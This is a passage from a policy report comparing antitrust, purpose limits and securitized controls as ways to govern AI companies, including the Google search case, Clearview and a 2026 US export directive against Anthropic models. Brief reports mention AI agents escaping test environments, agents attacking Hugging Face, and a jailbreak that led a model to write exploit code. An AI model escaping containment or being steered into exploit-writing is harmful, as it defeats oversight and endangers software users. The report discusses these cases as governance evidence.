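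Critics are also suspicious of the companies' own warnings. In May 2026, Bender told the BBC that these warnings fit a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers (Tech Policy Lab, 2026, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*). That November, Gebru discussed the superintelligence story and the environmental harm from data centers in an interview, and said the data centers were not really necessary (Duran, 2026, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*).

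By then some of the executives were calling for restraint themselves. In September Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Amodei's plan starts with independent reviewers inside the companies, then moves to shared safety standards in democratic countries, and finally to global agreements. According to Homeland Security News Wire, it would also include strict limits on chip exports.

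The most useful reply from the critics' side is *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) by Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, and he thinks a race among a few unrestrained companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes. He objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly on the advice of a man whose company is winning the race and preparing to go public. He concludes that Amodei's warnings are a reason to stop trusting Amodei with so much power.

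That objection is about who should set the pace, and if anything, it gives a critic a reason to want some enforcement. A government that set the pace in place of the companies would have to know what they were training, and it could hardly take their word for it. It would need at least compulsory reports and outside audits, and also some monitoring of compute if it set a limit on training.

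## The antitrust reply: limiting firms instead of models

An ethics critic can reply that the charge of inconsistency assumes the wrong danger. On this view, the trouble with AI comes from a few companies that own the data centers, the data and the routes to customers, and so decide what kind of AI everyone else gets. The state should therefore limit what those companies own and how they use their position. Competition law (antitrust, in American usage) already lets it do so through the courts, one company at a time, without counting chips or inspecting foreign data centers.

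The antitrust reply depends on the claim, made in *Power and Governance in the Age of AI* (Myers West, 2024), that today's AI is "a creation of concentrated industry power". If this is true, a government that broke up that power would also change the technology.

### AI Now's proposals

A year earlier, the AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West 2023) traced the supply of computing power from chip design to the data center and found that one company or a handful dominated each important stage. Anyone who wanted to build a large model had to make a deal with these companies. Training GPT-4 probably cost more than $100 million, and few new companies could pay that much themselves.

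Cloud companies sold computing power to the leading AI laboratories at deep discounts, often in deals that gave the cloud companies a stake in the laboratories. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and had invested $10 billion in it. Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google already owned a tenth of the company. Vipra and Myers West argue that cloud companies want AI models to stay large because they have already paid for the machines. They also think these companies rush products to market to keep their lead, and they call this "toxic competition".

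Their main proposals are:

- Separation: a company that rents out computing power could not also build AI models or design chips.
- Equal treatment: cloud companies would have to serve every customer on fair terms, much as a railroad must carry everyone's freight.
- Early merger control: competition agencies would stop large technology and chip companies from buying up AI firms. The precedent they cite is the Federal Trade Commission's action against Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, a chip designer.
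- Limits on bundling: a dominant company could not use one product to force customers to take another, as might happen with Nvidia's chips and the software that programmers need to use them.

Separation and merger control are market-structure remedies, meaning they change who owns or controls what. None of the four proposals limits how large a model may be. But Vipra and Myers West claim that separation would benefit safety by removing the cloud companies' motive to rush and making clear which company has to answer for the safety and data choices behind a model.

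AI Now later presented antitrust as one part of a wider program. When a group of senators published a plan for AI policy, Kak and Myers West asked for fair competition and for rules requiring companies to show their products were safe before release. They also worried that the plan's $32 billion in public research money would strengthen the owners of AI infrastructure. The institute's 2025 recommendations were similarly broad.

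### How a competition case works

An American case against a monopolist usually begins out of public view. Before anyone files a lawsuit, the Justice Department can send a company a civil investigative demand, which compels it to hand over documents, answer written questions or provide witnesses. The company can ask a judge to narrow or cancel the demand. If the department sues, both sides gather more evidence and the court holds a trial. The government has to prove that the company used unlawful means to gain or keep its monopoly, because being large is not an offense. If the government succeeds, the court chooses a remedy, and either side can appeal.

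Merger control is quicker because companies must notify the government of most large deals in advance. An agency that expects a deal to harm competition can then ask a court to stop it before it closes.

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over internet search in October 2020. Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly. Google had paid phone makers and browser developers to make its search engine the default, under contracts that shut out rivals. It paid such partners more than $26 billion in 2021. About half of American searches went through these defaults, so competing search engines received too few queries to learn from and improve.

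The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, stop nearly all payments for default placement and report its investments. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, refused all three. Courts order a company to sell part of its business only "with great caution", and he found that Google also owed its position to lawful causes, such as having the best search engine. Chrome would be hard to detach, since it relies on Google's systems for sign-in, storage and security. A ban on payments might have made Google richer, because phone makers would probably have kept its search engine as the default to please their customers, and Google would have saved billions of dollars.

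Mehta instead banned the exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified rivals and license its search results to them. Google may still pay to be the default, but the deals can last only a year. In this report's terms, he imposed conduct rules on one company and did not change its structure.

### Inspectors at Google

The order is still intrusive. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) creates a committee of five technical experts, funded by Google, to check that the company obeys. After giving reasonable notice, the experts may interview any employee, copy any document, enter any building and study the company's source code.

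The judgment also protects Google. The company chose one of the committee's first three members, its employees may bring lawyers to interviews, and the members must keep what they learn confidential. If Google disagrees with the committee's reading of the order, it can go to the judge. Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* argues that this arrangement is stronger than the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which lets Google decide much of how it will comply.

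A critic who supports this judgment accepts that the state can use force against a technology company. Her objection to securitized enforcement must be about something else, such as secrecy, foreign inspections or the absence of a judge. Experts who can read Google's source code could also read an AI laboratory's training records, so she cannot object to inspectors in an AI company simply because they are inspectors.

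The case also shows that ordinary and security powers can mix. A rival that wants Google's data must pose no risk to US national security, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). Competition agencies can also be abused. In *Resisting American Techno-Fascism*, Radsch recommends antitrust as a defense against the alliance between technology companies and the Trump administration, but she also accuses Elon Musk of using the Federal Trade Commission against businesses that were reluctant to advertise on X. Those businesses can go to court, but doing so takes money and time.

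### Six years and counting

The main weakness of the antitrust reply is that enforcement is slow. The bans on exclusive contracts took effect in February 2026, but the rest of the judgment has taken longer. The committee's first three members started work in earnest only on March 30, after months of negotiation over their contracts. In early May the two sides still had not agreed on access to source code. The US Department of Justice expected rivals to begin receiving data in late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest.

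At a hearing on October 30, Mehta expressed concern that the process was still dragging on (Koenig 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). Google complained that the enforcers were demanding measures that went beyond Mehta's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

Both sides have also appealed. *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that Google asked the appeals court in May 2026 to throw out the entire decision. *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the government wants the court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that let Google keep paying Apple and others. The court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026),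 more than six years after the suit began.

AI changed a great deal in that time. No witness at the first trial described AI products as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing in April 2025 did. A similar case against an AI company could easily end with an order about products that nobody used any more.

### Could antitrust slow the largest projects?

Antitrust could still make very large models harder to finance. Suppose a laboratory can spend $1 billion on computing power and its cloud partner charges it half the market price. If separating the two companies ended the discount, the same money would buy half as much. Blocking acquisitions could have a similar effect. According to Vipra and Myers West, DeepMind sold itself to Google mainly because of the cost of computing power, so an independent DeepMind might have trained smaller models.

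But the effect might not last. Mehta found that AI companies have access to plenty of capital, so other investors could replace the cloud companies' money. Scher and colleagues also cite a threefold annual gain in efficiency. At that rate, a laboratory that lost half its computing power would make up the loss in under eight months (log 2 ÷ log 3 ≈ 0.63 years).

Forced separation would probably cause more delay than the loss of a discount, especially at Google, which designs chips, runs a cloud business and builds models. Engineers would spend months separating systems they had built to work together. But Mehta's reasons for not making Google sell Chrome suggest that a court would hesitate to order it. The government would first have to prove that an AI company had unlawfully gained or kept a monopoly, and Mehta called the market for generative AI "highly competitive" in the same opinion.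 Monopoly is still arguable, since OpenAI had put its own share of the American market at about 85 percent in December 2024, but new companies were entering and rivals kept overtaking one another in quality. Congress could order separation by statute without waiting for a violation.

Even then, an American order would do nothing to stop DeepSeek from training a model in China.

### Does competition speed AI up?

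If antitrust works as intended, it produces more competitors, and they may race harder than a monopolist would. Economists have long disagreed about how competition affects innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large companies with some market power innovate well, partly because they can bear the risks. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from a new product, which would replace sales it already makes.

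The search case favors Arrow. Mehta found that Google's contracts had reduced the incentive to invest and innovate in search, and he designed his remedies to restore it. The remedies should also help AI developers a little. Rivals may use the shared data to serve users of their own AI products. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) predicts that annual renegotiations will give companies, especially generative AI companies, a chance to win default placements. The law firm Winston & Strawn notes in *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* that rivals may not train language models on the search results they license, but can earn money from those results while building AI systems with other data.

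Vipra and Myers West would reply that concentration causes the racing. A cloud company rushes out AI products to protect its cloud business, and an independent laboratory would not have that motive. This seems right but incomplete. They also write that anyone competing in large models will eventually have to build bigger ones than the current best. An independent laboratory would still face that pressure, perhaps more of it, because it would have no other business to support it.

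Their own evidence about cloud computing is also mixed. Nvidia wanted more competition among its customers, so it gave smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave early access to its best chips. CoreWeave then borrowed $2.3 billion against its chips, and Microsoft signed a deal to rent computing power from it. A new competitor brought in new money and gave a large AI company another supplier. But chips were scarce, so some of this may only have moved them between data centers.

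The answer probably depends on whether a lack of money would slow small companies more than competition would speed them up. Ten small companies might each be unable to afford the largest training runs, which would slow development at the frontier. But if all ten could raise the money, none could safely wait while the others went ahead. A monopolist could take an extra year to test a model without losing its customers, although it could also use its profits to train something much larger.

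More competitors would also make a voluntary slowdown harder to arrange. Today, Amodei's proposal that AI companies slow down together needs only a few of them to agree. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also be breaking antitrust law. Congress could exempt safety agreements, but an ethics critic who distrusts these companies would have good reason to oppose letting them write the terms.

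### Whether the reply meets the charge

The reply succeeds for AI Now because the institute wants to reduce the power of a few companies, competition law is a sensible means to that end, and the institute has not asked for a cap that antitrust would fail to deliver. It has even defended antitrust as good for innovation, an argument that a group trying to slow AI down would be unlikely to make. In 2023 it praised an executive order in which President Biden answered the rise of foreign monopolies with "the promotion of competition and innovation by firms small and large".

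The antitrust reply does not help a critic who wants to use antitrust to enforce a cap on AI development, because breaking up a company does not limit what the resulting companies may train. She can drop the cap and still argue for antitrust, but she should then say that her goal has changed.

She could also keep both if she accepted some domestic compute monitoring. Congress could appoint a committee like Google's to examine American companies' training records, with a judge to hear objections.

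She might object that Google had to lose a trial before the experts arrived, whereas inspectors enforcing a cap would visit companies that had done nothing wrong. That difference matters, but antitrust agencies can also act before a company does anything wrong. An agency blocks a merger because it predicts harm, and early merger control is one of the measures AI Now recommends most strongly.

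## The purpose-limit reply: forbidding uses and setting conditions

A company can obey every antitrust law and still sell software that guesses whether job applicants are lying. Ethics critics who worry about such products can ask for purpose limits, which confine data or an AI system to stated uses or forbid a use outright. They can also ask the state to set conditions that companies must meet before selling a system. To enforce these rules, a regulator needs to know what a company did with people's data or what it sold, but rarely how many chips it has.

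### Conditions and bans in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, contains the best-known purpose limit. Article 5 lets an organization collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars it from later using the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. Lawyers call this purpose limitation. The same article requires data minimization, which means the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires.

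Suppose a gym photographs its members to stop people from using a friend's card. Checking the photos at the front desk fits that purpose, but selling them to a facial recognition company does not. If checking names would work just as well, taking the photos at all may breach the minimization rule.

The GDPR leaves some room for new uses, for example when people consent to them, but Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain practices outright. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists manipulative or deceptive techniques, social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition at work and in education, with limited exceptions. Workers' consent does not exempt an employer from the ban on emotion recognition. The bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual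 turnover, whichever is higher.

### The American case for bright lines

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. In August 2023 the AI Now Institute and two advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), published *Zero Trust AI Governance*, which proposes rules to fill this and other gaps. The paper calls for agencies to start by enforcing existing laws, including those against discrimination and consumer fraud. It then calls for Congress to pass bright-line rules, which set a clear test and leave officials little discretion.

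The proposal would ban emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring, facial recognition in public spaces, and fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers. Companies could not use most personal data for a second purpose or pass it on to others. They could collect sensitive data only when strictly necessary to provide something the person had asked for.

The three groups argue that complicated rules favor the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large companies can afford paperwork that small ones struggle with, and an audit by the company or a contractor it pays may find very little. A ban is easier to enforce. If the law forbids facial recognition in shops, an official who finds a shop using it does not have to prove that the system was inaccurate or biased.

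Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, who work on privacy law, endorse these bans in *Against AI Half Measures* and give a further reason for them. They think American policy has relied on four "half measures": transparency, reducing bias, ethical principles, and giving individuals more control over their data. All four are worth having, but none forbids much. A facial recognition system that works equally well on everyone, for instance, is also better at tracking everyone. They want lawmakers to ask whether some AI systems should exist at all, and to stop treating the technology as inevitable.

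That would support premise one if it were a demand to limit AI development. But the authors also say that lawmakers should not "reflexively ban AI technology en masse", and they choose which systems to prohibit by what the systems do. An emotion detector would be illegal even if it ran on an old laptop, while a far more capable model that designs proteins would be unaffected.

Bright lines are harder to draw than the proposals suggest. A company that sells emotion recognition to employers could rename it "attention measurement", and a regulator would then have to decide whether the ban covered it. Judges and agencies routinely deal with such evasion, but doing so requires some of the case-by-case judgment that bright lines were meant to avoid.

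### Who has to prove what

The two proposals also shift the burden of proof to companies. A regulator usually has to show that a product is harmful before taking it off the market. Under *Zero Trust*, companies would have to show that their AI systems are not harmful before releasing them, and independent auditors would check the systems every year afterward. Hartzog and colleagues suggest that licensing could do the same by requiring companies to justify their systems before release.

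AI Now Institute and its partners want AI to meet strong requirements before release, as drugs must, though they do not necessarily want an equivalent agency for AI. A drug manufacturer tests a compound on animals, then puts it through three phases of human trials, and only about one in ten drugs that enter those trials wins approval.

A drug trial works because the manufacturer names the illness the drug is supposed to treat. It is much less clear what the maker of a general-purpose chatbot would have to prove. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, warn that licensing standards are hard to define without specifying an application. They add that licensing might protect established companies from competition, which would work against the critics' antitrust program. These doubts do not come only from the industry's allies, since one co-author,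 Deborah Raji, is among the researchers who have accused the safety community of distracting from present harms.

The difficulty also affects premise one. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system that is meant to do any task. If they are right, no company could prove that a general-purpose model is harmless, and a strict burden of proof would keep every such model off the market, which is a more severe limit than the 2023 pause letter asked for. A regulator could accept weaker evidence, such as good results on tests for known risks, but then most large models would probably pass.

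A critic who favors the strict version wants something close to a development cap. She could still enforce much of it through product approval, because a company that wants to sell a model has to apply. But a company that trained a model only for its own use would have no product to submit. *Zero Trust* would require companies to demonstrate compliance throughout development, and an agency could check that only if it knew which models were in development.

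### Complaints, orders and deleted models

Enforcement often begins with a complaint. A worker may notice that a camera is rating her mood, or a journalist may find her photo in a database. The regulator can then demand documents, inspect the system or order an audit. If it finds a violation, it can fine the company and order it to stop. Hartzog and colleagues would also let people sue companies directly and would hold executives personally liable. They cite a case in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, both punished the alcohol marketplace Drizly for poor data security and imposed continuing obligations on its chief executive.

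A fine may not deter a company that can keep what it built. *Zero Trust* therefore praises the FTC for forcing companies to delete algorithms they trained on "ill-gotten data".

The FTC's 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, shows how this works. According to the FTC's complaint, the company told users it would apply facial recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on, but for most of them it was on by default. Everalbum extracted millions of faces from users' photos and used them to help develop facial recognition technology, including services it sold to other businesses. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

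The order required Everalbum to delete:

- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts;
- the face embeddings, which are numerical descriptions of facial features, of users who had not consented to them;
- any models or algorithms it had developed, even partly, with biometric information from the app's users.

Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and 90 days to delete the rest. After each deletion, it had to confirm to the FTC in writing, under penalty of perjury, that the material was gone. The FTC could ask for further sworn reports and inspect the company's records.

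The FTC therefore relied largely on the company's word that it had complied. An engineer could have kept a copy of a model on a private drive, and the agency might never have found out. For most purposes this is good enough, since a company that wants to stay in business has little reason to risk a perjury case over a model it can no longer sell openly. It would not satisfy someone who thought a single surviving copy could cause a catastrophe.

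### A civil regulator that asks about compute

Purpose limits do not depend on how much computing power a company uses, but the EU AI Act also contains a compute threshold. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

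The threshold is not a cap. A company may train a much larger model if it meets these duties.

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The 3 percent figure is larger for any company with turnover above €500 million.

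These are strong powers, but they are not securitized. The AI Act is a law about the EU's single market, and it exempts AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. A company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union. President Biden's 2023 order also asked developers about their training compute, but the legal authority for that came from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about national defense. Governments can ask for much the same information under a security law or a market law, so asking about compute isn't in itself securitization, and a critic who objects to using the first need not object to using the second.

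The Commission has mostly used its powers to ask questions. On August 24 its AI Office sent developers of general-purpose models their first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. In early November it also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been in which their agents escaped from test environments, and which of these had affected Europe.

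According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. She said requests for information were the first step, and the Commission could then open investigations.

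Some groups want enforcement to move faster. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from three organizations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The letter urges EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the rules, so that the Commission's questions lead to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. It also points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those on compute use.

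The main weakness of the European example is that the AI Office can require a developer to report a training run but has not yet shown that it could catch a false report. To do so, it might need the power to check developers' figures against cloud companies' records. An ethics critic who supports the AI Act would need a particular reason to oppose that power.

### The company that would not pay

Clearview AI is the hardest test of the purpose-limit reply so far. The American company scrapes photos of faces from the internet without asking permission and sells searches of them to police forces and other clients. By 2024 it said it had more than 50 billion photos (Fortune, 2024). Its business is an almost perfect target for purpose limits, since people post photos for their friends and Clearview uses them to identify strangers for the police.

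Several European regulators agreed that this was unlawful. Authorities in France, Italy and Greece fined Clearview millions of euros, and in 2022 the United Kingdom fined it more than £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data. The Dutch authority investigated on its own initiative and after complaints from individuals. The EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* reports that the authority found no legal basis for the company's processing of the data of people in the Netherlands. In September 2024 the authority fined Clearview €30.5 million and issued four orders, with further penalties if it did not comply.

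Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable (Biometric Update, *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*). The company never filed an objection with the Dutch authority and, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024), thereby lost the right to appeal. But the authority still had to collect the money from a company with no office in the EU. The lack of an office also means that each national authority can fine Clearview only on behalf of people in its own country (heise online, *Clearview*).

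In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb said that Clearview had not paid its European fines, and it filed a criminal complaint against the company with Austrian prosecutors (The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025)). The GDPR lets member states make some violations a crime, and Austria has done so. If prosecutors take the case, Clearview's managers could face prison, which would matter most if they traveled to Europe. The Dutch authority has also looked into holding them personally liable. Criminal prosecution and personal liability are highly coercive, but both are part of ordinary law enforcement.

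The British case is still open. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal reversed most of that decision in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from October 19 to 21, 2026, and no judgment had been reported by early December. Clearview argues that it only collects and organizes images, and that British law covers foreign companies only if they monitor people's behavior themselves. It also told the court that the order to delete data would put it out of business, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. The company has reason to exaggerate, but the claim is plausible because a photo of a face often doesn't show where the person lives. Deletion may therefore worry Clearview more than any fine has.

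Another of Clearview's arguments is more worrying for ethics critics. According to its opponent Privacy International, the company argues that data processing that forms part of a service to foreign states falls outside British data protection law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview's lawyer said that all 236 of its clients are police, military, investigative or national security bodies. The court will need to decide this argument only if it first accepts that Clearview does not do the monitoring itself. If Clearview won on this argument, purpose limits would fail where a foreign government wanted the surveillance for its own security work. The AI Act's national security exemption leaves a similar gap, which includes many of the military uses that Khlaaf and colleagues consider most urgent.

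Courts elsewhere have given the regulators more help. In February 2026 the Court of Appeal for British Columbia upheld a ruling against Clearview, although a company may have stopped doing business in the province before regulators act. Borden Ladner Gervais' *Beyond BC* (2026) explains that under the province's law, a company may use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. This purpose limit applies even when the law does not require consent. In the United States, Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that a federal appeals court has thrown out a settlement between Clearview and people whose photos it used, partly because the settlement offered many of them so little.

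Clearview's defiance is evidence that civil regulators can't restrain every company everywhere. It is weaker evidence about the leading AI developers, which sell to millions of Europeans and would lose a great deal if the Commission shut them out. They answered the Commission's first requests for information. Clearview has no comparable European business to protect, so European regulators can do more to its potential customers than to the company itself. The Dutch authority, which has jurisdiction over Dutch companies, banned the use of Clearview in the Netherlands and threatened to fine organizations that work with it.

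### Would data rules make models smaller?

Like the opt-in rule that Gebru favors, other strict data rules might limit model-building without mentioning it. A regulator who read the GDPR strictly could forbid much of the training that companies do now, because "training a general-purpose model" is hardly a specific purpose, and a developer who scrapes everything she can find on the internet will struggle to explain why all of it was necessary. But the most capable chatbots have been on sale in the EU for years, so European regulators have not applied the law that way.

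*Zero Trust* would go further by banning most secondary uses of personal data. Developers could still use computer code, mathematics, licensed books and text generated by other models.

From a safety advocate's point of view, the rules might also limit the wrong abilities. A model trained on few personal photos or private messages will be worse at identifying strangers and imitating individuals, which is what many ethics critics want. But it could still become very good at breaking into computers, since a model can learn this from code and technical manuals, as people do, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need personal photos.

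Deletion orders could have a larger effect, because a company could lose everything it spent on a model. If training costs $100 million and the company sees a 10 percent chance that a regulator will make it destroy the model, its expected loss is $10 million, plus lost sales. Spending several million dollars to check the data would then be worthwhile. The company would probably collect data more carefully, perhaps with some delay, but it would have no particular reason to train a smaller model.

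### Use bans after a model's release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a deletion order can remove only the developer's own copies. A use ban can still work, because it applies to whoever uses the model. An employer who runs a downloaded model to rate workers' emotions breaks the AI Act just as one who buys the service from a large company does. Regulators can also locate and fine employers, and workers can complain about them.

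Individuals are much harder to catch. On December 2, 2026, the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Victims can complain to national authorities or go to court, and the AI Office enforces part of the ban. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the same day the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to question Google, Apple and Meta about how they keep such apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks.

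This approach should make the apps harder to find, and most people who would have used one on impulse may give up. It will not stop someone who already has an image model on his own computer. To catch him before he shares a picture, the authorities would have to monitor people's private computers, which ethics critics would rightly oppose. The critics can accept that some offenders will escape. That would be intolerable if the forbidden use were designing a pandemic virus. Someone who feared that use would have to act before the model's weights became public or, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, control the biological materials instead.

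## Where civil enforcement ends: tests and hard cases

A fine for selling emotion-recognition software is clearly ordinary enforcement, while an airstrike on a data center is securitized. Export licenses, compulsory inspections and trade bans are harder to classify. An ethics critic who relies on ordinary enforcement but rejects the securitized kind needs a way to classify them.

### Six tests

The following six tests are this report's own synthesis and have no legal standing. They break the earlier definition of a securitized instrument into separate questions.

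1. Whom does the state watch? A civil regulator mostly watches firms that do the regulated activity. A security agency may watch people because of their nationality or associations.
2. What purpose does the state give? Protecting workers, customers or the environment is a civil purpose. Defeating an enemy or surviving a threat is a security purpose.
3. Which institution holds the power? It may be a court or a competition authority, or it may be the military or an intelligence agency.
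4. Are decisions public, and can the people they affect appeal to someone independent?
5. Does the rule reach abroad? A government that acts outside its own territory usually leaves behind the courts that would restrain it.
6. What is the final sanction? A company that keeps refusing may lose money or a license, its managers may go to prison, or another state may attack it.

These tests are matters of degree, and a measure can be civil on some and securitized on others. Publicity and appeal should probably count most, because they let people discover and correct mistakes on all the other tests. Reach abroad and the threat of prison are weak evidence of securitization by themselves, as the Clearview cases showed. Military force is stronger evidence, and the draft superintelligence agreement is securitized on this last test because it allows member states to destroy hardware in other countries.

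### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

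Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company would need a license "until further notice" before exporting or transferring either model to any country or any "foreign person". That included foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

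Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the provision, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The other is a regulation that lets Commerce tell a particular company that it needs a license if its product might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

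Both grounds were doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns certain countries, while the directive covered foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access.

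Commerce might answer that a foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the replies, which is called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from its runnable version. Such reconstruction is possible but laborious, and the export rules do not treat giving the runnable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is weaker if distillation is easier than reconstructing source code, and Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories use distillation.

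The controls lasted eighteen days. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick dropped the license requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back.

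It is hard to tell how much danger the directive averted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but refused harmless requests more often.

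No court ruled on the directive. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned. The US Code exempts export-control decisions from the general statute that lets people ask courts to review agency actions, so Legion had to argue instead that Commerce had exceeded its powers. But a security label does not always prevent judicial review. When Anthropic challenged its separate designation as a supply chain risk, the government had to hand over the record behind its decision. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls that record "slim".

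The directive counts as securitized on most of the tests. Its stated purpose was to keep a technology from foreign military intelligence. It sorted people by nationality, applied worldwide, and took the form of a confidential letter that the public first read when Bloomberg obtained a copy. Lutnick also threatened criminal penalties. Only the institution looks civil, since Commerce is not part of the military or the intelligence services.

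A critic can object to all this and still want the state to be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic itself took this position, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that Dario Amodei had endorsed testing in the style of a drug regulator that June, and that the administration used "exactly that authority" on his company days later. The effect may have been similar, but the administration's authority differed from that of a drug regulator, which publishes its requirements in advance, applies them to every manufacturer, and gives reasons when it refuses.

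Civil law can also act quickly, which matters because supporters of the directive could fairly reply that a dangerous jailbreak cannot wait for a hearing. A food regulator can order contaminated meat off the shelves in a day, and a judge can issue a temporary order and hear the other side the following week. The directive lacked the hearing afterward. The episode also gives some support to Maréchal's advice to judge a power by the government that would hold it. This administration had already blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop limits on military use, though that does not prove the directive was a reprisal.

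### The data center moratorium bill

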